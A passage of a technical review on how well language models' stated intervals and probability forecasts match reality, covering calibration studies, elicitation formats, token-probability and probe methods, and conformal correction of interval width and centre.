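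This is a shared bias, so someone who knew the answers to some of the health questions could correct the rest. Tripling the odds would be more sensible than adding 22 points to every estimate. Both methods turn 18% into 40%, but tripling the odds turns 2% into only 6%, while adding 22 points turns it into 24%.

The evidence for the lean is incomplete. Hobor and colleagues don't report the average signed error, and a gap between two medians can exaggerate the typical error, for example if the true values cluster into rare and common conditions. They do report that the models were closer to the truth than a forecaster who always answers 50% on 97.5% of the conditions with a true value below 20%, but on only 57.8% of those above 50%. They infer that models default to low percentages when uncertain.

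Beating the naive answer is harder for common conditions than for rare ones. Any estimate under 50% beats it when the true value is below 20%, but only an estimate above 50% can beat it when the true value is above 50%. The models must therefore have answered more than 50% for at least 57.8% of the common conditions, so a default to low numbers can't explain most of their answers for those conditions.

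The same study also shows errors in width. Coverage was low in every subject, including personality, where the models beat the naive forecaster 88.9% of the time. If the widths were right and the errors normally distributed, the centres would have to be off by 2.1 standard deviations to reduce the coverage of 95% intervals to 44%, and by 3.3 to reduce it to 9%. Shifts of that size in all four subjects are hard to believe. The results are easier to explain if the intervals were far too narrow, and on health questions also too low. The researchers had to widen the intervals several-fold to reach 95% coverage.

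### Errors that survive repetition

Asking a model the same question again may not reveal that its interval is centred in the wrong place. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly various features affect an outcome, such as the sale price of a house. The errors in repeated responses, compared feature by feature, had an average correlation of at least 0.93, and rephrasing the prompt hardly lowered it. In a longer test with the Gemini model, the average of 20 responses was no closer to the truth than a single response.

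This conflicts with the perception tunnel, at least for questions of this kind, because that theory depends on responses differing, and Zou and Liu found very little variation to combine. Treating the 20 responses as independent evidence would shrink the range to less than a quarter of its width and leave its centre just as wrong.

Much of the error arose because the models tended to report how the outcome varies with one feature on its own. A regression coefficient instead describes how the outcome changes with that feature while the others stay fixed. Larger homes have more bedrooms, for instance, so prices rise with the number of bedrooms, even if an extra bedroom adds little to a home of a given floor area. On Californian housing data, this confusion accounted for 97% of the squared error. Once Zou and Liu removed its contribution, the correlation between different models' errors fell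 from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. Neither a revised prompt nor an algebraic conversion of the answers fixed the problem.

An error can recur in every response without being a shared bias. A model could overstate the effect of one feature and understate that of another every time it is asked. If two models answered zero for every feature, their errors would correlate perfectly, but this would reflect ignorance rather than a shared bias. Unless something predicts the direction of the error for each feature, the right fix is still a wider interval, as it was for Clara.

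### Forecasts of growth

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, studied quantities that grow ever faster and may then collapse, as in epidemics and housing bubbles. For their main test, they used FreeCiv, the strategy game that also appears in later work by Lee and colleagues. They gave 28 models a report on a game in progress and asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or territory, at seven horizons. They scored all five percentiles together and compared each model's scores with its general capability, measured by an index built from many benchmarks.

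At the nearest forecast horizon, more capable models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy. They tended to be less accurate at the furthest horizon, where the correlation was −0.42.

Merrill and colleagues scored each quantile separately and traced the reversal to the upper end of the forecasts. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. On the four quantities that often decline during a game, the correlation for the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at the nearest horizon to −0.57 at the furthest, while the correlation for the 10th percentile stayed roughly flat. More capable models followed the growth more closely and raised their upper quantiles but kept their lower ones about the same, so their ranges widened and shifted upward.

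To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which an intervention eventually cut transmission. The models were given 60 days of rising case numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models again did worse. They did better on series that grew in a straight line and then dropped suddenly, so a sudden drop isn't enough to make more capable models do worse. Real data gave similar results.

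| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| FreeCiv, furthest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
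| Influenza in US regions | +0.14 |

Measles is the most convincing of the real cases because the researchers used all 1,339 state seasons with adequate data. For COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation, they chose episodes in which they knew the trend had broken. They attribute the null result for influenza to its milder growth.

A comparison within one family of models suggests that both size and training contribute. Merrill and colleagues compared the 70-billion and 405-billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training made the long-range score at least ten times worse on 41% of simulated epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

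Most of these tests gave the models only unlabelled numbers. Naming the country and start date turned the COVID-19 correlation positive, but naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but still extrapolated the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

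Counting outcomes suggests that the forecasts were too low, although the evidence above suggests they were too high. On the four FreeCiv quantities, 61% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile at the furthest horizon. The medians were nearly right, with 44% of outcomes below them, so the main fault was that the upper part of the range was too narrow. For measles 16 weeks ahead, 21% of outcomes fell below the 90th percentile and 10% below the median, so most of those forecasts were much too low. By this measure the more capable models did better, because more outcomes fell below their higher upper quantiles.

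The count and the score give different results because the score depends on the size of each miss. If 1,000 people fall ill, a 90th percentile of 300 adds a penalty of 630 points, while one of 100,000 adds 9,900. A few extrapolations that are far too high can therefore outweigh many forecasts that are moderately too low. Merrill and colleagues attribute the penalty to ordinary seasons, in which cases stayed well below the raised upper quantile. But on average across the models, outcomes fell below that quantile only about a fifth of the time, so such seasons can't have been typical.

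The two measles figures also give rough, separate estimates of how wrong the intervals' centres and widths were. If the errors were normally distributed, which is a crude assumption for epidemics, the centres would be too low by about 3.5 times the standard deviation implied by the forecasts, and the errors would be spread 2.7 times as widely as the forecasts implied. Correcting only the centre would then raise the coverage of the 80% interval to about 37%, and correcting only the width would raise it to about 50%, so the intervals would need both corrections.

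The November 2026 study by Lee and colleagues confirms that the models' forecasts tend to be too low. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile 25% of the time, but they did so 56% of the time in FreeCiv at 150 turns ahead and 82% of the time for measles at 20 weeks. The reversal did not recur in the new FreeCiv test, where more capable models scored better at every horizon. The two tests differed in their models, games and scoring, so it isn't clear why the reversal disappeared.

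That study also includes something close to the repair that worked for Boris. Lee and colleagues built a simple forecast by taking a quantity's current value and adding the changes seen in other games. Its average score was 0.070, where lower is better, against 0.402 for the best model. Most quantities grow strongly after the models make their forecasts, and records of other games show this more directly than a report on a single game can. The models underestimated this growth, and data from past games could have corrected the error. But the simple forecast also took its spread from the other games, so the improvement can't all be credited to its better centre.

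### Predicting the usual direction

*Predictive Credit*, by Ning, Li and colleagues, seems to offer a plainer case. In one of its experiments, a model proposed changes to machine-learning setups and explained what each would do. It stated a direction for 111 changes and predicted improvement for 109 of them, but only 64 of the 111, or 58%, did improve results.

This need not be a location error like Boris's, though it resembles one. If every change has a 58% chance of helping and nothing distinguishes the good ones from the bad, a forecaster who has to name one direction should say "improvement" every time. To show a location error, the researchers would need to find that the predicted sizes were too high on average, and they don't report this. In another experiment, on 24 prediction tasks from the public repository OpenML, they report that the model's numerical forecasts were about as accurate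 as always forecasting no change, with average errors of 0.0837 and 0.0834 respectively.

Stock forecasts provide better evidence of a lean. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models prices, indicators and news up to a certain date and asked for a stock's future return. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 predicted a gain on 69% of the 396 tasks, although only 51% of the stocks rose, and it got the direction right 78% of the time. Together, these figures mean that about 20 of every 100 forecasts wrongly predicted a rise and only about 2 wrongly predicted a fall. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, were equally one-sided. The researchers kept only tasks where the available evidence supported the move that followed, so the models often predicted gains when the evidence pointed to losses.

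Guo and colleagues also found that the predicted moves were typically about 40% of the size of the actual ones. This is weaker evidence of an error, because even the best estimate can be smaller than the actual move. If a stock is equally likely to rise or fall by 5%, the best single estimate of its return is zero.

They did test a uniform correction of size. Multiplying a small model's forecasts by a constant chosen on separate data raised its score from 24.0 to 31.6 out of 100, and using a different constant for each horizon raised it to 34.2. Training the model on past forecasting tasks raised it to 47.0. So a shared error in size explained a substantial part of the shortfall, but most of the improvement required better judgement about individual stocks.

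### Why extra width bought so little

If intervals are centred far enough from the outcomes, widening them modestly will catch very few more outcomes. This may have happened in the OpenML experiment, where explanations widened the 80% intervals by 21% without raising coverage. Subtracting the average width from the average interval score leaves the penalties, which show how far the missed outcomes fell outside the intervals. Without explanations, the average miss was about 0.127 beyond the nearer bound, or twice the average width of the whole interval. Explanations moved each bound outward by only about 0.006.

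A few extreme cases inflate that average. The six cases, out of 144, that involved a dataset of Brazilian house prices produced 37% of the error in the point forecasts. Even so, a range would have to be about five times as wide to include an outcome that falls two interval-widths outside it.

In the experiment with the 111 stated directions, the 80% intervals for the change in accuracy doubled in width, from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, when the model received an explanation. Coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. If every interval had doubled around its old centre and the errors were normally distributed, coverage would have reached about 90%. The average interval score got worse, rising from 19.3 to 23.1, because the added width raised the score far more than the reduction in penalties for misses lowered it.

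Misplaced centres could explain this, but so could models widening their intervals on the wrong questions. If ten out of a hundred equally wide intervals become eleven times as wide, the average width doubles, but coverage can rise by ten points at most. Results for another measure in the same experiment make the second explanation more likely. Its intervals became more than nine times as wide on average, while coverage went from 48.8% to 51.3%. If every interval had grown that much, few outcomes would have stayed outside. Similarly, when Hobor and colleagues let models reason for longer, the intervals widened with no reliable change in coverage. Deciding between the explanations would require comparing the widths and errors of individual forecasts.

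Information that moved the centre of the interval had a much larger effect. Ning and colleagues created 40 tasks in which a learning system received additional squared terms. These terms raised accuracy by an average of 11.4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the underlying relationship was curved, and lowered it by 1.1 points in the half where it was linear. The forecasting model had no information about which kind of task it faced unless a note specified it.

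| Note given to the model | Average error of the estimate | Coverage of 80% intervals | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 points | 49% | 49.4 |
| True | 3.8 points | 66% | 18.2 |
| False | 8.2 points | 41% | 58.4 |

Without the note, the model was in Clara's position, where the truth could be in either of two places. The true note removed most of that uncertainty and cut the score by nearly two thirds. Coverage was still below 80%, so the ranges were too narrow or imperfectly centred even with the right information.

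### A lean in one subject may not hold in the next

Correcting one set of estimates for an error found in another is risky, as two studies of Americans' health show. Hobor and colleagues found that models' estimates of health statistics were too low, whereas Renda and colleagues found that they tended to be too high. The studies used different models and asked for different statistics, so they can both be right. But raising the estimates in Renda's study to correct for the error Hobor found would have made them worse.

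Stated intervals sometimes need little correction. In the third experiment in *Predictive Credit*, the model that did badly on OpenML forecast the effects of changes to systems that predict whether chemicals are toxic. On the main measure, its 80% intervals contained 80% of the outcomes without explanations and 83% with them.

Forecasts of yes-or-no events also lean in different directions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models overestimated the probability of events by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), models ranged from leaning strongly toward "no" to leaning strongly toward "yes".

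In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 everyday, business and health scenarios. They added the two percentages, subtracted 100, and called a positive result optimistic. Fourteen models had positive results, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones. The model again mattered more than the subject, accounting for 35% of the variation in results compared with 4%.

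Cho and Koshiyama measured a tendency to overstate whichever outcome the question names. "Optimistic" is a doubtful label for this, because overstating failure raises the result as much as overstating success. A model that puts success at 50% and failure at 65% would count as optimistic. The training that turns raw models into assistants lowered the tendency in all five of the Alibaba Qwen models they tested and raised it in all four Llama models.

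Another common bias is towards caution. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 tended not to give very high probabilities, even to events that did happen and even though it had access to the market's odds. Lee and colleagues found that all 24 of their models overestimated the probability of rare events in a city simulation. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Probabilities too close to 50% are roughly what a range that is too wide would produce, so these results don't fit the general claim that models are overconfident.

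*AIA Forecaster* (2025) improved its system's accuracy by pushing the probabilities towards 0 or 1. A typical correction of this kind leaves 50% unchanged and turns 80% into 92%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied it to its own models' forecasts, and the average error score got 1.7% worse. The correction is meant for forecasts that are too cautious, and these evidently weren't.

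The direction of a model's error can change with the prompt. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), most models were overconfident, but two Claude Sonnet models given a narrative prompt put a probability of about 50% on events that happened 80% of the time.

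## The case that the width depends on how the question is asked

A language model generates a stated interval as text, like any other reply, so the interval's width may depend more on the wording of the request, or on the ranges people usually write, than on any underlying uncertainty. In that case, "too narrow" partly describes the answer format, and the same model could have quite different coverage on the same questions if asked differently. Both earlier explanations instead treat the interval as a measurement of what the model believes, and they disagree about whether that belief is too confident or in the wrong place.

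### Requests for different confidence levels

Bahaj and colleagues tested this most directly, in a study with three phases. In the generation phase, Bahaj and colleagues asked for a lower and an upper bound and told the model how sure it should be that the answer lay between them, from 60% to 95%. In the refinement phase, they merged several responses to a question or asked the model to improve on them. In the evaluation phase, they counted hits and checked whether the intervals grew with the requested confidence. They used nearly 7,000 questions and two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. These are GPT-4o-mini's hit rates with the plain prompt:

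| Requested confidence | Financial questions | Medical questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 16% | 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 18% | 61% | 68% |
| 90% | 19% | 60% | 68% |
| 95% | 21% | 60% | 67% |

On general knowledge, the model's coverage was 28 points too low at the 95% confidence level and 9 points too high at the 60% level. Whether its intervals are too narrow therefore depends on the confidence level the researchers asked for.

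Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between an interval's length and the requested confidence. This is weak evidence, because they pooled raw lengths for answers of hugely different sizes. One general-knowledge answer, 9.8 trillion, is half the sum of all 1,606 answers. If every interval's length were proportional to its answer, and doubled between the 60% and 95% levels, the correlation would still be only about 0.01. They found that relative length did vary with how much the model knew about a question. They conclude that the models couldn't adjust their confidence on instruction.

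The flat hit rates are better evidence, though they could also arise if the models widened their intervals but the true answers were still too far away to be included. The refinement phase makes that less likely. When the researchers combined nine of GPT-4o-mini's intervals for a question, given at various confidence levels, into one that ran from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound, coverage rose from 18% to 55% on financial questions, from 60% to 82% on medical ones and from 68% to 85% on general knowledge. A wider interval would therefore have included many of the answers the model missed. Coverage on general knowledge fell to 59% when the researchers instead asked the model to propose a better interval after seeing its earlier ones.

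Newer models widen their intervals when asked for more confidence, though not by enough. Qin and Andriushchenko also tested prompts that didn't state a confidence level. GPT-5.4's intervals then covered 68% of outcomes and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 67%. Specifying 90% raised coverage to 75% and 74%, and improved the average interval score by more than a third for both models. Specifying a level adds no information about the silver market or any other subject of the questions, so the narrower ranges did not reflect all the uncertainty the models could express.

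Stated confidence in a single answer also depends on the format of the question. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) measured confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and through a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.07 to +0.25, partly because 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate. But the measures also contradicted each other. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Even when the model gave a numerical rating of at least 90, it passed 27% of the time.

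### Four ways to obtain an interval

The simplest method is to ask for **two bounds**, as in the FermiEval test of rough estimates in powers of ten. A model asked how many pounds of ants there are on Earth might reply "9 to 12", meaning 10⁹ to 10¹². Within one reply, the model has to estimate how likely the possible answers are and find the bounds that cut off the right share of the probability at each end.

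Asking for several quantiles divides the task into smaller questions. In one version of their test, Renda and colleagues asked for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles and explained in words what the outer ones mean. In the other, the model chose a type of distribution and set its parameters. Switching versions made no important difference to the results for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and neither did changing the system prompt, the randomness of the output or the amount of reasoning. This is the best evidence against the view that width depends on format, but it is limited because the researchers asked for a whole distribution in both versions, with detailed instructions about uncertainty, rather than simply for a range.

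People's intervals contain the truth much more often when they give the two endpoints separately than when they give a range. Psychologists who asked for 80% intervals found that the truth fell inside 39% of the time when people gave a range, and 57% of the time when they gave a low point and a high point in answer to separate questions. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a related finding that people are less overprecise when they have to assign a probability to every part of the range of possible values.

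**Sampling many answers** produces an interval without asking the model about its uncertainty. The researcher asks for a single best answer, perhaps 100 times, and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the replies as the bounds. The width then measures how much the model's answers vary. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, showed that this variation is already present inside the model before it writes a digit. They had a small model, Llama-2-7B, continue series of numbers, and trained probes (small networks that read a model's internal activations) to predict the quantiles of its sampled answers. On artificial series, the probes' 90% intervals contained about 91% of the samples.

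But that interval covers the model's own answers, not necessarily the truth. If all 100 answers share an error, as repeated responses largely did in Zou and Liu's study of regression coefficients, the interval will be narrow and in the wrong place. The spread also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, varied it for an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of replies that agreed with the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed at about 37%. Anyone measuring uncertainty by the spread of replies would have concluded that the model knew much less at the higher temperature.

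The last method is to **read token probabilities**. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a number or a fragment of either. Epstein and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to answer each FermiEval question with a single whole number, and recorded the 20 most probable first tokens. They rescaled the probabilities of the whole numbers among them to add up to 100%, then collected numbers, starting with the most probable, until the total passed the nominal level. For the ants, suppose the model assigns 45% to 11, 25% to 12, 12% to 10, 6% to 13 and 4% to 20. The first four add up to 88%, so a 90% set also has to include 20. To calculate the interval score, they used the full span of the set, here 10 to 20.

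### Better coverage with a worse score

Reading the token probabilities raised coverage a great deal, but it didn't always improve the interval score, where lower is better.

| Nominal level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage from token probabilities | Score of stated intervals | Score from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
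| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

When the true value falls outside the interval, the penalty is 20 times its distance from the nearest endpoint at the 90% level, 40 times at the 95% level, and 200 times at the 99% level. Widening an interval by the same amount can therefore worsen the score at 90% but improve it at 99%.

The scores allow a rough estimate of the trade-off between wider intervals and smaller misses. Suppose that at every level the token intervals were on average 10 powers of ten wider than the stated ones, and that the average distance of misses, counting hits as zero, was 0.28 powers of ten smaller. The score would then rise by 4.4 at the 90% level (10 − 20 × 0.28), fall by 1.2 at 95% and fall by 46 at 99%. The actual changes were +5.4, −2.9 and −46.5. The real widths must have varied somewhat with the level, but an increase of about this size is plausible because of how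 Epstein and colleagues scored the sets. In the ants example, one improbable number increased the width from 3 to 10.

At the 99% level, token probabilities reduced the share of misses from 36% to 10%, but on the same rough assumptions they reduced the total distance of the misses by only about a quarter, so most of the extra hits must previously have been near misses. On those assumptions, the remaining misses were about nine powers of ten outside the interval on average, too far for any reasonable widening to catch. Some may reflect a limit of the method rather than of the model's knowledge, since the method reads only the first token, and the minus sign of a negative exponent may be a separate token.

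So GPT-4o-mini's 63% coverage is partly a result of asking it for two bounds. But if its token probabilities were sound and it had only failed to report them accurately, the 90% intervals that the researchers took directly from those probabilities should have scored better. The test is imperfect, because a span that has to include every stray number differs from the central 90% of a distribution. The method also can't be used on many models, because their developers don't reveal enough of the token probabilities.

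### Asking for several estimates at once

People's estimates often improve when they make two and average them, which suggests asking a model for several estimates in one reply. Their spread might indicate the model's uncertainty, and their average might be less biased than a single answer. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested the effect on bias. In one example, a model put the probability of a statement at 2% when asked directly. When asked for several estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, the model gave five, ranging from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

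In a larger experiment, Jhang gave four models, including Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 4, two kinds of problem with exact answers. In one, the model had to update a probability given new evidence. In the other, the text described two groups by either their success rates or failure rates and asked for the overall chance of success. The table shows the average error size in percentage points.

| Request | Updating a probability | Success or failure wording |
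|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| One estimate after working through the arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Five estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Asking for five weighted estimates thus doubled the error on one kind of problem and removed most of it on the other. On the updating problems, asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points, but when Jhang ignored the weights and took a simple average of the same five estimates, the error changed by only 0.05 points. The request must therefore have changed which estimates the models wrote.

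The effect also depends on the model. In another test, Jhang told models that an outcome had occurred and then asked how likely it was. Asking for five estimates increased the average error by 10.7 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These are errors in the average estimate, so the format can change the centre of the suggested range as well as its width. A correction for bias learned with one prompt may not work with another.

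### What forecasters leave unstated

If the wording of a question distorts the uncertainty a model states, the model's internal activations might be a better measure of its uncertainty. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict from these activations whether a forecaster's answer would be correct. The questions had short written answers, so the results are about confidence in an answer rather than the width of an interval.

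Their 8-billion-parameter forecaster was overconfident when it reported high confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were correct 70% of the time, and those with 75% were correct 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. In Zhipu's GLM-4.7-Flash, the gap was 0.287 for stated confidence and 0.054 for the probe.

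A probe learns from thousands of past answers marked right or wrong, and anyone with that record could also correct the stated numbers, replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%. The 8-billion-parameter forecaster's stated confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones as well as the probe did, so correcting it might have worked about as well. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues did correct the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration, and the result was slightly better calibrated than the probe. The probe's results therefore don't by themselves establish what the paper's title suggests, that the models know how uncertain they are and don't say so.

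The evidence of unstated knowledge is stronger for the larger GLM-4.5-Air. The probe gave a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's stated confidence. The probe still did better when the researchers excluded cases in which the model had mentioned a probability during its reasoning. Rescaling the stated numbers couldn't produce this improvement, because it wouldn't change their order.

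Even so, reading a model's internal state can't recover a correct answer that the state doesn't contain. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer without reasoning first and examined the probabilities of its possible answers. When its leading answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among those answers. Reasoning hardly changed its stated confidence, and mostly made it more certain of the answer it already favoured.

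### Narrow ranges as informative answers

People may give narrow ranges because they want their answers to be useful as well as right, as in the example of the house sale. They may treat a request for a 90% interval much like an everyday question and give up some accuracy to be informative.

The account explains why people give similar ranges whether they are asked for 50% or 99% confidence, since nobody specifies a level in ordinary conversation. It also explains why asking for low and high points separately works better than asking for a range. A narrower range rules out more possibilities, but "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million" as an answer to "What number are you 95% sure the population exceeds?" The account also fits an experiment in which people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many contained the true value. Their average answer was about six, so they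 didn't believe their own ranges were 90% intervals.

A model could acquire the same habit without any intention to inform, because it learns from text in which people write such ranges, and developers then train it to give answers that people find helpful. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, the answer included an unrequested "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million with no probability attached. This account also fits the lower coverage of ranges when the prompt specifies no level and the higher coverage of sets built from token probabilities.

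But the argument applies only in part. It can't explain why the models that Renda and colleagues tested tended to overestimate, or why the intervals that agents calculated with standard formulas still missed the true values. It also predicts that asking for separate percentiles should remove most of the problem. Yet when Merrill and colleagues asked for percentiles, most measles outcomes 16 weeks ahead still exceeded the models' 90th percentile.

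The experiment with ten intervals would be easy to repeat with a model. If the model gave a hundred 90% intervals and then, shown the list, estimated that 65 contained the true value, its ranges would be narrower than its own assessment warranted, and a better way of asking might widen them to match. If it estimated 90, the overconfidence would extend beyond the way it writes ranges.

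## What conformal correction changes and what it leaves alone

A developer who has a model's past intervals and the true answers can adjust the next interval so that coverage reaches the nominal level. The standard method is conformal correction, which sets the size of the adjustment from past misses. It raises coverage whether the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place. The versions that researchers have applied to language models' stated ranges keep the model's centre and change only the width. Another version can also move the centre, so it can remove a shared bias like Boris's 1.42 °C.

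### From past misses to an adjusted interval

Suppose a model has answered nine questions and happened to give the same 80% interval, 40 to 60, each time. The true answers were 55, 58, 63, 66, 68, 70, 71, 74 and 79. Only two of them lie inside the interval, and the other seven are all above it. Split conformal correction, the most common kind, then takes four steps:

1. The developer sets aside questions with known answers that played no part in building the forecaster, for example in choosing the prompt. Here these are the nine questions.
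2. Each question gets a score for how far the truth y fell outside the interval from L to U, which is max(L − y, y − U). The score is positive for a miss and negative for a hit. The nine scores are −5, −2, 3, 6, 8, 10, 11, 14 and 19.
3. The developer sorts the n scores and takes the one in position (n + 1) × the nominal level, rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 14.
4. Both bounds of the next interval move outward by that amount. If the model says 40 to 60 again, the corrected interval is 26 to 74. (Had the model's intervals been too wide, the amount could have been negative, and the interval would have shrunk.)

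The third step uses n + 1 because it counts the new question along with the old ones. If this tenth question is of the same kind as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The probability that it ranks among the lowest eight is 8/10. When it does, the score is at most 14 and the corrected interval contains the truth, so the coverage is 80%.

This argument holds whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the model. It requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely, so nothing sets the new question apart from the old ones. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) prove in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* that coverage is then at least the nominal level and, if no two scores are equal, exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1).

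The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine questions the developer might have drawn. With one particular set, coverage on future questions could easily be 12 points higher or lower, which is one standard deviation. With 500 past questions and a nominal level of 99%, the standard deviation is only about 0.4 points.

### Why the centre stays where it was

Epstein and colleagues used exactly this score on FermiEval, measuring distance in powers of ten. If q is the amount learned from the past scores, the new midpoint is

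((L − q) + (U + q)) / 2 = (L + U) / 2

and q cancels. In the example, the corrected interval is still centred on 50, although the nine truths average 67. To reach the answers that were too high, the method also had to extend the range down to 26, and none of the nine answers was below 55.

Hobor and colleagues needed a different score, because their questions ranged from percentages to quantities in the thousands and no single amount could suit them all. They had asked the models for a point estimate p as well as the two bounds, so they divided each error by the width of the stated interval:

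score = |y − p| / (U − L)

new interval = p − q(U − L) to p + q(U − L)

The new interval is centred on p for any value of q. If the model's point estimate was 50 each time in the example, the eighth score is 24/20 = 1.2, and the corrected interval is again 26 to 74.

The two methods differ when the next question is on another scale. For a stated range of 400 to 600 with an estimate of 500, the first method gives 386 to 614 and the second gives 260 to 740. They also differ when the estimate isn't in the middle of the range. For a stated range of 40 to 60 with an estimate of 45, the second method gives 21 to 69, which is centered on the estimate even though the original range wasn't. Centering helps if the model's point estimates are more accurate than the midpoints of its ranges, but it can't correct a bias that both share.

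### Correcting each end separately

Romano and colleagues also describe a version that adjusts each bound by its own amount. The lower bound uses the scores L − y and the upper bound uses y − U. An 80% interval leaves 10% at each end, so each bound uses the score in position 10 × 0.9 = 9, which is the largest.

The largest score for the upper bound is 19, so that bound rises from 60 to 79. The largest score for the lower bound is −15, because the smallest true value was 15 above it. A negative score moves the bound inward, so the lower bound rises from 40 to 55. The new interval, 55 to 79, is centred on 67 and half as wide as 26 to 74. Its coverage is also 80%, since a tenth true value has a one in ten chance of falling below all the other nine and a one in ten chance of falling above them.

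The midpoint moves by half the difference between the two amounts, here (19 − (−15))/2 = 17, which is nearly the average error of the original intervals. If a developer had estimated a bias of 17 from other questions, shifted the intervals to 57 to 77 and then applied the symmetric correction, the result would also have been 55 to 79.

With a long record, correcting each end separately would help Boris as much as adding 1.42 °C to each guess, whereas symmetric correction would only widen his range. Separate correction would help Anna and Clara no more than symmetric correction, because their misses divide evenly between the two sides. *Bias-Aware Conformal Prediction for Metric-Based Imaging Pipelines* (2024) proves that a constant bias doesn't affect the length of intervals corrected separately at each end, while the upper bound on the length of symmetric intervals grows in proportion to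 the bias. If every true value in the example were 10 higher, the symmetric interval would widen from 48 to 68, while the separately corrected one would stay at 24.

When there is little bias to remove, correcting each bound separately usually makes the intervals somewhat wider. On eleven standard prediction datasets, Romano and colleagues found that separate correction raised the average width of a neural network's 90% intervals from 1.40 to 1.58, with about the same coverage. Separate correction also needs more past questions, because each bound depends on a rarer kind of miss. With fewer past questions than the table lists, the third step requires a score beyond the largest in the record, and only an infinitely wide interval would have the guarantee.

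| Nominal level | Fewest past questions, symmetric | Fewest past questions, each end separately |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 199 |

Coverage can also overshoot by more with the asymmetric version. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives the limit as 2/(n + 1), twice that of the symmetric version. A developer can also use a compromise between the two. In *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares*, Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2026) start from symmetric intervals and use the data to determine how far to depart from them. They report that allowing some asymmetry helps when the underlying model is biased or the sample is small.

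### What happened to language models' intervals

Epstein and colleagues learned the amounts for the symmetric correction from 500 FermiEval questions. On the other 500, the correction brought the models' coverage close to the nominal level, as expected from the theory. It also improved the average interval score for every model at every level.

| Nominal level | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Grok 4 Fast | Average reduction |
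|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.0 → 21.6 | 27.9 → 20.8 | 28.9 → 23.3 | 25% |
| 95% | 63.7 → 43.6 | 55.6 → 42.7 | 59.3 → 42.6 | 28% |
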